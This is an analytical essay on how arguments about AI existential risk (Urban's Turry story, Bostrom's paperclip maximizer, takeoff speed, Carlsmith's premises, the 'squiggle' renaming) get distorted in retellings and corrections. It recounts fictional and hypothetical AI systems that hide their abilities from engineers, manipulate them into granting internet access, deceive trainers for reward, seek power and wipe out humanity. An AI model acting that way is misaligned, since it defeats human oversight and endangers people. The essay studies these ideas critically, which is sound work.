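Urban's main example is Turry, a machine that a small company builds to handwrite marketing notes. Its goal is to write and test as many notes as it can, as quickly as it can, while improving its accuracy and efficiency. Turry becomes superintelligent, hides this from the engineers and persuades them to connect it to the internet for an hour. A month later it kills everyone with poison gas and starts covering the Earth with stacks of notes that read "We love our customers."

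An online reading group was partway through *Superintelligence* when Urban's posts appeared. Its organisers also had to shorten the book, but they kept Bostrom's categories. *Superintelligence 12* lists three ways in which a very capable AI could go disastrously wrong:

- In *perverse instantiation*, the AI achieves its goal in a destructive way that nobody foresaw, such as by paralysing people's faces into smiles.
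- In *infrastructure profusion*, it uses up resources as the AI in Bostrom's paperclip factory does.
- In *mind crime*, it runs simulations of minds that matter morally and treats them badly.

Turry is an example of infrastructure profusion. Urban also gives an example of perverse instantiation, in which an AI told to make people happy puts electrodes in their brains. He doesn't distinguish between the two, but most readers of an introduction don't need the labels.

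Wait But Why uses Bostrom's term "mind crime" for people shutting down a trillion conscious copies of human brains, whereas Bostrom uses it for harm done by an AI. Key phrases also outlasted facts in the chains of medical summaries.

A more important change concerns whether the AI understands what people want. In the story, Turry "knew humans better than humans know themselves". But when Urban discusses solutions, he writes that designers must give an AI "a deep understanding of human values", and he imagines people screaming "Wait that's not what we meant!" A reader could easily conclude that the AI has misunderstood its orders, which is the version of the argument that Loosemore and Andreessen attacked. *Superintelligence 12* rules out this reading in two sentences by giving the same answer Bensinger had given Loosemore, that the AI would know what people meant but have a different goal.

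Turry's goal also changes within the post. At first it is to write as many notes as possible. Later Urban says Turry wants to be good at writing the note, and finally that it wants to be the best writer of that note it can be. The stacks of paper follow from the first goal, but a machine that only wanted to write well would have much less use for them, so a reader who remembers the later wording may find the ending absurd.

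### From "any goal" to "almost any AI"

*Superintelligence 9*, the reading group's summary of the orthogonality thesis, keeps Bostrom's "in principle" and both his uses of "more or less". It also lists his exceptions and three ways of predicting what a highly intelligent agent will want. According to Wait But Why, Bostrom believes that "any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal".

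The shorter sentence matters because Urban uses it to show more than that an AI like Turry could exist. He treats anyone who expects a superintelligent system to move on from its original goal as projecting human traits onto machines, writing that "Humans get 'over' things, not computers". Bostrom, however, had allowed for agents that deliberately change their goals.

Urban later concludes that "almost any AI will default to Unfriendly AI, unless carefully coded", where "unfriendly" means harmful to humanity. This is a forecast about real systems, and the orthogonality thesis can't support it alone. Urban gives further reasons, including the usefulness of resources and the difficulty of stating a safe goal, and he keeps an important condition by writing "unless carefully coded". The full post includes most of the argument's steps, but readers may still think the orthogonality thesis proves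 more than it does.

The reading group's summaries also drift from their sources. *Superintelligence 9* says that an agent with "almost any ultimate goals" would want to stay alive and control money, which is broader than the "wide range" of goals in Bostrom's 2012 paper. *Superintelligence 12* says that for an AI that wants exactly ten paperclips, more checking is "always" worth more than stopping, but Bostrom claimed this only if checking has no relevant downside. The notes below the summary partly make up for this by adding that an AI with a short time horizon or a dislike of risk might have little reason to expand.

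### How suddenly an AI would become superintelligent

Bostrom calls the move from human-level AI to superintelligence a "takeoff". A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Urban gives these definitions correctly and reports that Bostrom considers a fast takeoff the most likely. In the reading group's account, *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks likely but does not rule out a slow one.

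Bostrom's reasoning rests on a simple equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making an AI smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Once the AI does most of the work of improving itself, optimization power grows with its intelligence. How fast the AI improves then depends on how recalcitrance changes.

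Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI at level 1 reaches level 2 in its first week of working on itself.

1. If recalcitrance stays the same, the AI doubles its level every week and passes level 1,000 in about ten weeks.
2. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the AI gains one level a week and needs 999 weeks, or about 19 years.

Urban mentions that each improvement may be harder than the last, but he attributes this idea to people who doubt that human-level AI is near. He does not say that Bostrom's own estimate depends on whether this is true.

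The reading group's organiser found Bostrom's argument for a relatively fast takeoff unconvincing. The argument depends on the AI reaching the point where it does most of the work on itself, and this step seemed weakest to the organiser because that point may be a long way off. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, for example, and its employees spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save only 0.05% of its working time, far too little to set off rapid growth.

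This simplification matters because Urban's conclusions depend on speed. He writes that humanity will have only one chance to get superintelligence right, and that the first such system could permanently suppress its rivals if it were even a few days ahead of them. If the takeoff lasted five years, a lead of a few days would matter much less, and people would have more time to notice a problem and respond.

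### A date that no expert gave

Urban took his dates from a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller. Müller and Cannon later criticised the classic argument. The survey's median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and gave superintelligence a 10% chance of following within two years and a 75% chance within 30.

Nobody asked the experts how long the transition would take with 50% probability. Urban estimated 20 years, which is reasonable, since a straight line between the two answers they did give yields about 19. He added this to 2040, got 2060, and told readers that it was a rough figure. But near the end of the post he attributes the date to the experts, writing that "the median expert put that moment at 2060".

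Muehlhauser pointed out that the 2040 figure combined several surveys, and that most respondents in some of them were not AI scientists. The most-cited AI scientists gave a median of 2050, which by Urban's method would put superintelligence at 2070. Muehlhauser also noted that a very quick transition was a minority view, as Urban's second post shows. Turry's rapid rise is therefore a scenario that the median respondent considered unlikely.

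### What Muehlhauser corrected

The table lists some of his corrections and whether they change what a reader should conclude about the danger.

| What Urban wrote | How Muehlhauser answered | Does it change the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists had recently emulated the brain of a flatworm | They had not | Hardly, since emulating brains is only one route to advanced AI |
| The human brain has 100 billion neurons | A newer estimate is 86 billion | No |
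| In most current models, AI reaches human level by improving itself | Human engineers will probably do most of the work until shortly before that point | Yes, because people would have more chance to intervene |
| Ninety minutes after reaching human level, an AI could be 170,000 times more intelligent than a person | Some learning has to wait for slow processes in the world | Yes, because it makes the fastest scenarios less plausible |
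| An AI's motivation is whatever its programmers made it | Most AI programs, including Siri, had no overall goal | Yes, because the argument is about systems that pursue goals |
| Turry "turned Unfriendly" | It was unfriendly from the start but too weak to do harm | Yes, because good behaviour in a weak system would then be poor evidence of safety |
| Many groups were trying to build AI that improves itself | Almost nobody was working on the kind that could cause an intelligence explosion | It makes the danger less urgent, but doesn't affect the argument |

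Urban made one of these corrections himself later in the same post, where he writes that Turry did not switch from friendly to unfriendly and "just kept doing her thing". The last correction applied to 2015 and is out of date, since leading AI companies now openly aim to automate AI research.

Muehlhauser's correction about goals applies to many AI programs of the time, but much of Urban's argument is unaffected. Muehlhauser expected goals to become more important as systems became more autonomous, because nobody can write a rule for every situation. His example was a military drone, which receives a destination and works out its own route. Urban also reports that Bostrom described three kinds of superintelligent system, the oracle, the genie and the sovereign, but omits a fourth kind covered in Bostrom's chapter, the tool. *Superintelligence 12* notes that a tool AI is meant not to pursue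 goals, though it was an open question whether that idea made sense.

Muehlhauser strongly agreed with Urban that people who warn about AI are not talking about machines turning evil, and he was tired of explaining this even to AI scientists. He also agreed that the first human-level systems would probably be very alien, unless someone deliberately made them human-like or built them by copying a human brain.

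Popular accounts sometimes make a warning less alarming. Urban placed the worried experts on "Anxious Avenue", where people think very good and very bad outcomes are both plausible. Muehlhauser replied that many of them were more pessimistic than that, and were roughly 65% to 85% confident that superintelligence would lead to human extinction.

The correction Muehlhauser considered most important concerns whether developers could add safety later. Urban doubted that they could build a powerful AI first and then revise its goal. Muehlhauser suspected that for most designs no choice of goal would be enough to make the AI safe. He compared the problem to giving a security expert three years to make Microsoft Windows impossible to hack. The expert would have to start from a different system, because nobody designed Windows for that purpose.

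In October 2017 Muehlhauser revised this passage and added a dated footnote explaining that other researchers disagreed about how hard the problem is. He remained pessimistic but gave the more optimistic views substantial weight. His original 2015 reply had presented one side of this dispute as a correction.

Not all of Muehlhauser's other corrections are improvements. Urban called the human brain the most complex object in the known universe, and Muehlhauser objected that an African elephant's brain has three times as many neurons. That objection works only if complexity means the number of neurons. He also did not comment on Urban's phrase "any level of intelligence", which differs from Bostrom's wording.

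In a comment under the reply, Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, wrote that Urban's post came much closer to getting it right than almost anything else he had seen for the same audience. That seems fair, since most of the factual slips could be corrected without changing the argument, and someone who had imagined evil robots would learn a good deal from the post. The claim about a fast takeoff, which should have included the words "or moderate", is a more serious problem because so many people read it and it affects what they will think anyone can do about the danger.

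### A shorter account of the same book

Aibrary's *The Paperclip Apocalypse*, a 13-minute podcast about *Superintelligence*, is an example of a shorter retelling. The table compares it with the two longer accounts on the five comparison questions.

| | The reading group, 2014 | Wait But Why, 2015 | Aibrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents? | "More or less any" combination of intelligence and goal is possible | "Any level" of intelligence with "any final goal", and "almost any AI" is unfriendly by default | An AI converges on the same means "no matter what" its final goal is |
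| How certain? | A fast or moderate takeoff is likely | A fast takeoff is the most likely | The takeoff "will be a sudden, explosive jump" |
| Under what conditions? | Speed depends on effort and on how hard the AI is to improve | Nobody has carefully coded the AI to be safe | People have not put in an immense amount of work on safety |
| How does the harm come about? | Three kinds of failure | The AI pursues the goal its programmers gave it | The AI follows an order to maximise paperclips |
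| Possibility, test or event? | Possibility | Fictional story | Thought experiment |

The podcast makes it clearer than Urban's post does that the AI would know people don't want to become paperclips. When one host raises this as an objection, the other answers, "Exactly. It would know." The podcast also keeps Bostrom's refusal to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

The podcast's closing summary includes the sentence "The default outcome is doom", which turns the title of Bostrom's eighth chapter, "Is the default outcome doom?", into a statement. Bostrom does argue in that chapter for taking the possibility very seriously. The host also says that Bostrom's point "isn't that we're doomed", so an attentive listener will understand that the outcome can be changed, but anyone who repeats only the more quotable sentence will leave that out.

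The podcast also misreports an endorsement by Elon Musk. It says that he recommended the book and said "it" was like "summoning the demon", but Musk was talking about developing AI, as Urban's post correctly reports. Muehlhauser had predicted a similar error. He quoted an article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two others that compared AI to a message announcing the arrival of aliens. The comparison was Russell's, but Muehlhauser expected people to credit Hawking because he was more famous.

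### A forecast with a year in its title

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, tells a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity in 2030. Kokotajlo and his colleagues explained that 2027 was roughly their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median dates were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028.

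The most likely year in a forecast can differ from the median. Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%. Someone who retells this forecast as "human-level AI will arrive in 2027" presents a 20% chance as a certainty.

The title *AI 2027* encourages people to retell the scenario as a prediction for that year, so Kokotajlo and his co-authors share responsibility for that retelling. The retelling also makes later changes to the forecast look larger. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his timeline, comparing 2027 with a new forecast that AI would be able to code autonomously in the early 2030s. He and his colleagues had moved their dates back, but part of the apparent delay came from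 comparing a new median with an old most likely year. They publicly objected to errors in the coverage.

### When authors shorten their own argument

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend a narrower claim than the title. Their claim covers only builders who use something like current techniques and understand AI about as poorly as people do now.

The book's title alone suggests that no superintelligence could ever be safe, so that only a permanent ban would help. The full claim leaves open that people could build one safely after learning much more, which is a reason to stop until they have. The title is the book's own wording, so a critic who attacks it is not misrepresenting the book, but the criticism may not apply to the full claim.

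Clara Collier made a different complaint in her review for the magazine Asterisk. She thought the case for near-certain disaster depended on a sudden jump to superintelligence, and that the authors had hardly argued that one would happen. Defenders of the book replied that a gradual rise would be dangerous too. If Collier is right, the popular version leaves out a premise that its conclusion needs. If the authors have instead dropped a premise they no longer rely on, as the defenders' reply suggests, the book's argument is different from the one in Urban's post.

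### Asking a language model for a summary

Many people now ask chatbots for summaries. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee tested how well this works for science in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025). They had ten models produce 4,900 summaries and checked whether each made a broader claim than the original text. For example, changing "the treatment was effective in this group of patients" to "the treatment is effective" would count.

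Most of the models overgeneralised, with rates of 26% to 73% for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B. Asking for accuracy tended to make the problem worse. Newer models generally did worse than older ones, though developers have since replaced all the models tested.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones written by people, and reported that the models' were nearly five times more likely to contain broad generalisations. This wording exaggerates a difference that is still large, because 4.85 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities. If 20% of the human summaries had overgeneralised, for instance, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean a rate of about 55% for the models, which is less than three times as high.

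The errors counted in the study resemble the change from "could in principle be combined" to "are independent". But the study's texts reported scientific findings, and a model may treat the qualifiers in a philosophical argument differently. The journalist Drew Clark, not the model, dropped the qualifiers when summarising ChatGPT's answer about AI takeover.

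## Corrections and restatements, and whether they spread

When writers notice that an argument has changed in retelling, some rename the idea, add a note to an old text, or write out the whole argument again. These corrections work only if other people pass them on, and they can lose words as they are repeated, just as the original did.

### From paperclips to squiggles

The best-known attempt at a correction by supporters of the AI risk argument is a change of name. GreaterWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a mirror of the LessWrong wiki entry, describes an AI that might want to fill the universe with "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles". Nobody would ask an AI for squiggles, so the new name rules out the version in which a factory owner's instructions go wrong.

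The mirror dates the entry's last edit to 5 April 2023, so it was renamed by then. In LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer*, complaints about the new name appear earlier in the activity list than a link to a post from 14 March 2023. Editors usually link new posts quickly, so the entry probably had its new name by mid-March.

Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer* lists its edits with the editors' names but no dates. Going by the order of the list, Raymond Arnold renamed the entry and added a historical note that stated as fact that the originally intended lesson was about inner misalignment. In his next edit, he attributed the claim to Yudkowsky, who "has since stated" it, which is as much as the known evidence supports.

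Much of the entry still teaches the older lessons. It explains most points with paperclips, quotes Bostrom's line about turning the Earth into paperclip factories, and presents the example as illustrating orthogonality and instrumental convergence. It concludes that programmers would have to give a safe AI human values, or the goal of working them out. This is advice about which goal to specify, so a reader could take either lesson from the corrected entry.

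Several readers objected on the entry's discussion page. One wrote that the new name "might be a handy vector for spreading awareness" of squiggle maximizers, but that "epistemically this makes no sense". In this reader's view, the two names stand for different ideas, and their shared origin doesn't justify giving one the other's meaning. Another thought the paperclip story was good for beginners, and asked where anyone had argued that molecular squiggles were a more likely outcome than paperclips or anything else. A third asked whether every superintelligence with an unintended goal would be a squiggle maximizer, or only some.

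In July 2024, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave an argument for squiggles in *A simple case for extreme inner misalignment*. Roughly, he suggested that more intelligent systems compress what they know into simpler forms, that their goals may be compressed too, and that a very simple goal could be satisfied by endless copies of something tiny. He presented this as his reconstruction of Yudkowsky's thinking and said he did not necessarily endorse it.

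The first objection seems right. If the two stories have different lessons, they need two entries that link to each other. Renaming the old entry also put posts about literal paperclips under a heading that doesn't describe them.

### Who has taken up the correction

The new name has not replaced the old one even among people who use the site. GreaterWrong's copy of the entry lists 14 posts published after 5 April 2023. Five have "paperclip" or "paperclips" in their titles, and none has "squiggle". Titles are only a rough guide, since a post can use one word in its title and the other in its text.

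Outside the forum, writers still tell the literal-instruction story. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) describes a paperclip company that builds an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, because they bring in money and please its customers. Marks adds in a footnote that the AI has not misunderstood anything and "did exactly as instructed, and that is part of the problem". The footnote guards against the idea of a confused AI but keeps the instruction that the renaming was supposed to remove.

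*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), by three law professors in Hong Kong, also repeats the version in which the AI misunderstands its instructions. The paper argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI even if the danger is uncertain. It uses the paperclip maximizer to illustrate "catastrophic consequences from misinterpretation", and compares it to Amelia Bedelia, a housekeeper in children's books who is told to dust the furniture and covers it with dust. Critics such as Loosemore found this version easiest to refute. The legal argument doesn't depend on it, since it needs only a grave and uncertain threat, but a lawmaker who took the comparison seriously might think that clearer instructions would solve the problem.

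The writer Nicholas Carr changed the story openly, so readers are unlikely to mistake his version for Bostrom's argument. Nielsen (2026), in the 13 February blog post *Is AI the Paperclip?*, introduces Carr's essay with an AI "tasked with making paperclips" and then quotes Carr's proposal to treat the story as a fable: "It's not really about AIs making paperclips. It's about people making AIs." Carr's point is that people are now using up the world's resources to improve AI. The post also describes Elon Musk's plans for AI in space as "exactly what Bostrom predicted", but Bostrom had written only about what could result from a mistake.

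In August 2026, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* credited Bostrom with a scenario in which "we program a superintelligent AI" to optimise paperclip production, and likened it to the wish of King Midas. It called Yudkowsky's smiling faces a slightly more realistic version of the same fable. The computer scientist Venkat Arun also starts from a single order in his undated post *Let's make paperclips!*, which calls the paperclip maximizer a thought experiment about "poorly specified" AI. But he suspects that a civilisation devoted to paperclips would need science, exploration and cooperation, and might develop something like friendship or art. He adds that if no central authority enforced the goal, machines that put fewer resources into paperclips and more into copying themselves would gradually take over.

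Arun started from the literal story and reached Yudkowsky's original concern, a nearly worthless future. He answers that a "barren objective does not necessarily produce a barren world". A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that a superintelligence would foresee the change and prevent it, and Arun concedes that a central controller might suppress most of the rogue machines.

None of these five paperclip passages mentions squiggles. They are a selected sample, so they don't measure how often people use either version. A search for paperclip stories could also easily miss a writer who had given up paperclips altogether. Three of the five name Bostrom as the source and closely match his 2014 factory story, so their writers have little reason to change it because of a note about Yudkowsky's intentions.

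The correction has spread further on the forum, but it lost a qualifier there. An introductory text asked readers to imagine giving a capable AI a harmless task, making as many paperclips as possible. A commenter objected that this was "not the original intended usage" and pasted in the wiki's historical note. The text's author replied that a later passage already acknowledged this. There, the author had written that the original paperclip maximizer "was an inner alignment problem". In their own words, both writers left out Arnold's qualifier, "Yudkowsky has since stated", although it was in the note the commenter had just pasted.

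Another forum writer kept the paperclips and changed only the origin of the goal. In this version, a man, John, asks an AI, Mary, for ten paperclips. She ignores him and makes mountains of them because a quirk of her training made her like paperclips. The story conveys the lesson that the renaming was meant to protect, without requiring a new word.

### What research on corrections has found

One obstacle to correction is the continued influence effect, in which people keep using a claim after learning that it was wrong. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still drew on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire.

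The effect may be small on average. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not entirely remove the influence of false claims, but the correlation was only −0.05 and barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim, and worse when people had heard the claim many times or when a long time had passed. The last two findings suggest that a story that has circulated since 2003 would be harder to correct.

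Participants in these experiments all receive the correction, but people outside the laboratory often don't. Jodi Schneider and colleagues (2020) examined how publications that cited a medical trial of omega-3 fatty acids described it. The trial was published in 2005 and retracted in 2008 because of falsified data. Of the 112 publications that cited it between the retraction and 2019, only five (4%) mentioned the retraction. This is a single case, but it suggests that getting a correction to people may be harder than persuading them to accept it.

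The number of people who see a correction can matter more than how persuasive it is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in twenty people who retell the paperclip story has seen the wiki's note, and that nine in ten of those accept it and pass it on. Then 4.5% of new versions will include the correction. A perfectly persuasive note would raise this to 5%, while doubling the number of people who see the existing note would raise it to 9%.

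All this research assumes that the correction is right. It was right about the falsified trial, but the literal paperclip story is a fair report of one thing Bostrom wrote, so someone who keeps telling it after reading the wiki may have judged the evidence correctly. In Jagiello and Hills's experiment, sending people back to the original text reduced errors but did not significantly reduce the bias towards bad news. In the paperclip case, doing so would not support the correction, because the two 2003 originals don't contain the lesson that the correction attributes to them.

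### Writing the argument out again

A canonical restatement is a text written to fix the agreed wording of an argument and replace looser versions. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith attempted one in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the argument into six premises about the period before 2070, and gave each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

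1. People become able to build AI that can outperform humans at important tasks, make plans and understand what power would allow it to do (65%).
2. They have strong incentives to build and use it (80%).
3. It is much harder to build versions that would not seek power in unintended ways than versions that would, but that people still find attractive enough to use (40%).
4. Some of these systems do seek power in such ways, causing more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
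5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product of the six numbers is about 5%. A sceptic who accepts the other five numbers but gives the third premise 10% gets about 1.3%. Readers can easily see where the two estimates differ, which is much harder with a story about paperclips. Reviewers who assigned their own probabilities reached totals ranging from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). Using the same wording did not bring the reviewers closer together, but readers could see which premises they disagreed about.

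A long list of conditions can make an outcome seem unlikely simply because there are so many probabilities to multiply, especially if people underestimate how much each step raises the probability of the next. The final figure is also easy to copy without its date or conditions. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, so someone who still quotes 5% as his view is out of date.

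Explicit premises also make a misreport easier to catch. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes Carlsmith's scenarios as ones where AI disempowers humanity, "ultimately leading to human extinction". But neither Carlsmith's fifth premise, which is about humanity losing power, nor his sixth, which is about whether that would be a catastrophe, requires everyone to die.

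Restatements by doubters have a different advantage, because doubters have more reason to look for missing steps. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace begins by setting out the case she criticises, which holds that superhuman AI systems would probably be goal-directed, that their goals would probably be about as bad as an empty universe by human standards, and that the future would then very likely be bad. Grace makes goal-directedness a premise that someone can deny, whereas the older four-step argument assumes that an advanced AI has goals.

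Grace then looked for gaps in the argument. She answered the claim that a slightly wrong version of human values would ruin everything by noting that image generators had learned to produce convincing human faces without anyone listing the features of a face. She also argued that, by the same reasoning, corporations should have destroyed the world, since they have goals and abilities that no individual has. She still considered the risk a reasonable concern, but could not see why anyone would think disaster overwhelmingly likely. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, who were more worried, were able to reply to her points one by one that same month because she had stated a version of the argument they recognised.

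Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann restated the argument in terms of current machine learning in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022, later revised). In their account, a system trained like today's models could learn to deceive its trainers because deception earns more reward. It could also develop goals that it keeps pursuing in situations unlike its training, and seek power to achieve them. Nobody in this version gives the AI a foolish order, so pointing out that no company would ask for unlimited paperclips does not answer it. Researchers can also test real systems for these tendencies, although finding one would not show that it will lead to a catastrophe.

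Swoboda and colleagues did similar work for the sceptics, whose arguments appear mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and posts. They reconstructed three. The best known is the Distraction Argument, which has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies direct attention to the future, and leads politicians to focus on future systems.
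2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of its premises. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the rise in investment. They thought it more likely that ChatGPT had increased both investment and worry. They also noted that academics and many others without the executives' interests had signed the best-known public statement about extinction risk. In survey experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed 10,800 people messages about AI and found that warnings of catastrophe did not reduce their concern about present harms. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't show how lawmakers divide their time.

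The reconstruction also leaves out a warning from one of its sources. A *Nature* editorial that Swoboda and colleagues cite also warned that doomsday talk encourages nations to race to develop AI, including for weapons. That would make the talk dangerous in itself, even if it distracted nobody, but the first premise doesn't include this effect. They say they are "less concerned with exegetic accuracy" and don't attribute the argument to any particular critic. This is honest, but it leaves nobody responsible for the wording, so Gebru or Thorstad can reply that the refuted argument was never quite theirs.

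### Clarification or change of argument

Some critics complain that supporters call a new argument a clarification of the old one. In *A Shift in Arguments for AI Risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski pointed out that Bostrom's book had relied on a sudden jump in AI's abilities, while newer arguments did not. He found little written explanation of what had replaced that premise. If supporters keep a conclusion after a premise fails, readers deserve to know whether new reasons support it or the supporters had already made up their minds. Collier raised a similar problem about Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

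Supporters can reply that there was no single argument to change. Some of the researchers who expected gradual progress never relied on a jump, so they had nothing to withdraw. A field's first statement of a problem is also often crude, and people who improve it are doing what critics normally ask for. This reply is fair when the old and new versions have different authors, but it works less well when the same person gives a new reason for the same conclusion, or when a community keeps recommending the old text.

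Ngo's restatement is a borderline case. In the abstract of the first version, which he wrote alone, he argued that without substantial action, advanced AI systems "will likely" pursue very undesirable goals. In the abstract of the later version, he and two co-authors argue that such systems "could learn" to do so. The later abstract doesn't mention that the claim is weaker, so a reader can't tell whether Ngo had become less confident or the three had settled on a claim they could all support.

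A useful test of a correction or restatement is whether it quotes or describes the earlier claim, identifies who made it, and gives a reason for the change. Carlsmith's note passes on the first two points, since it leaves the old 5% beside the new figure. Turner's criticism of his own work on power-seeking and Muehlhauser's dated footnote also pass. Swoboda and colleagues explain that philosophers use "existential risk" for permanent collapse or a lasting dystopia as well as extinction, then narrow the term to extinction and give their reason.

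Repeating a false claim when correcting it seems to help readers and is more honest, though people sometimes advise against it for fear of making the claim more familiar. Ullrich Ecker, Joshua Hogan and Stephan Lewandowsky (2017) tested this with fictional news reports, some of which later retracted a detail. Retractions that explicitly repeated the false detail reduced its influence more than retractions that avoided it.

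Passing the test does not show that a correction is true. The squiggle entry describes the reading it rejects, so its historical note would pass if the test required only that. But the note attributes the reading to "many people" who misinterpreted the example and doesn't mention Bostrom's own two versions. A better note would include both versions and say that Yudkowsky later described a different lesson as the intended one, and that nobody has found an early text stating that lesson.
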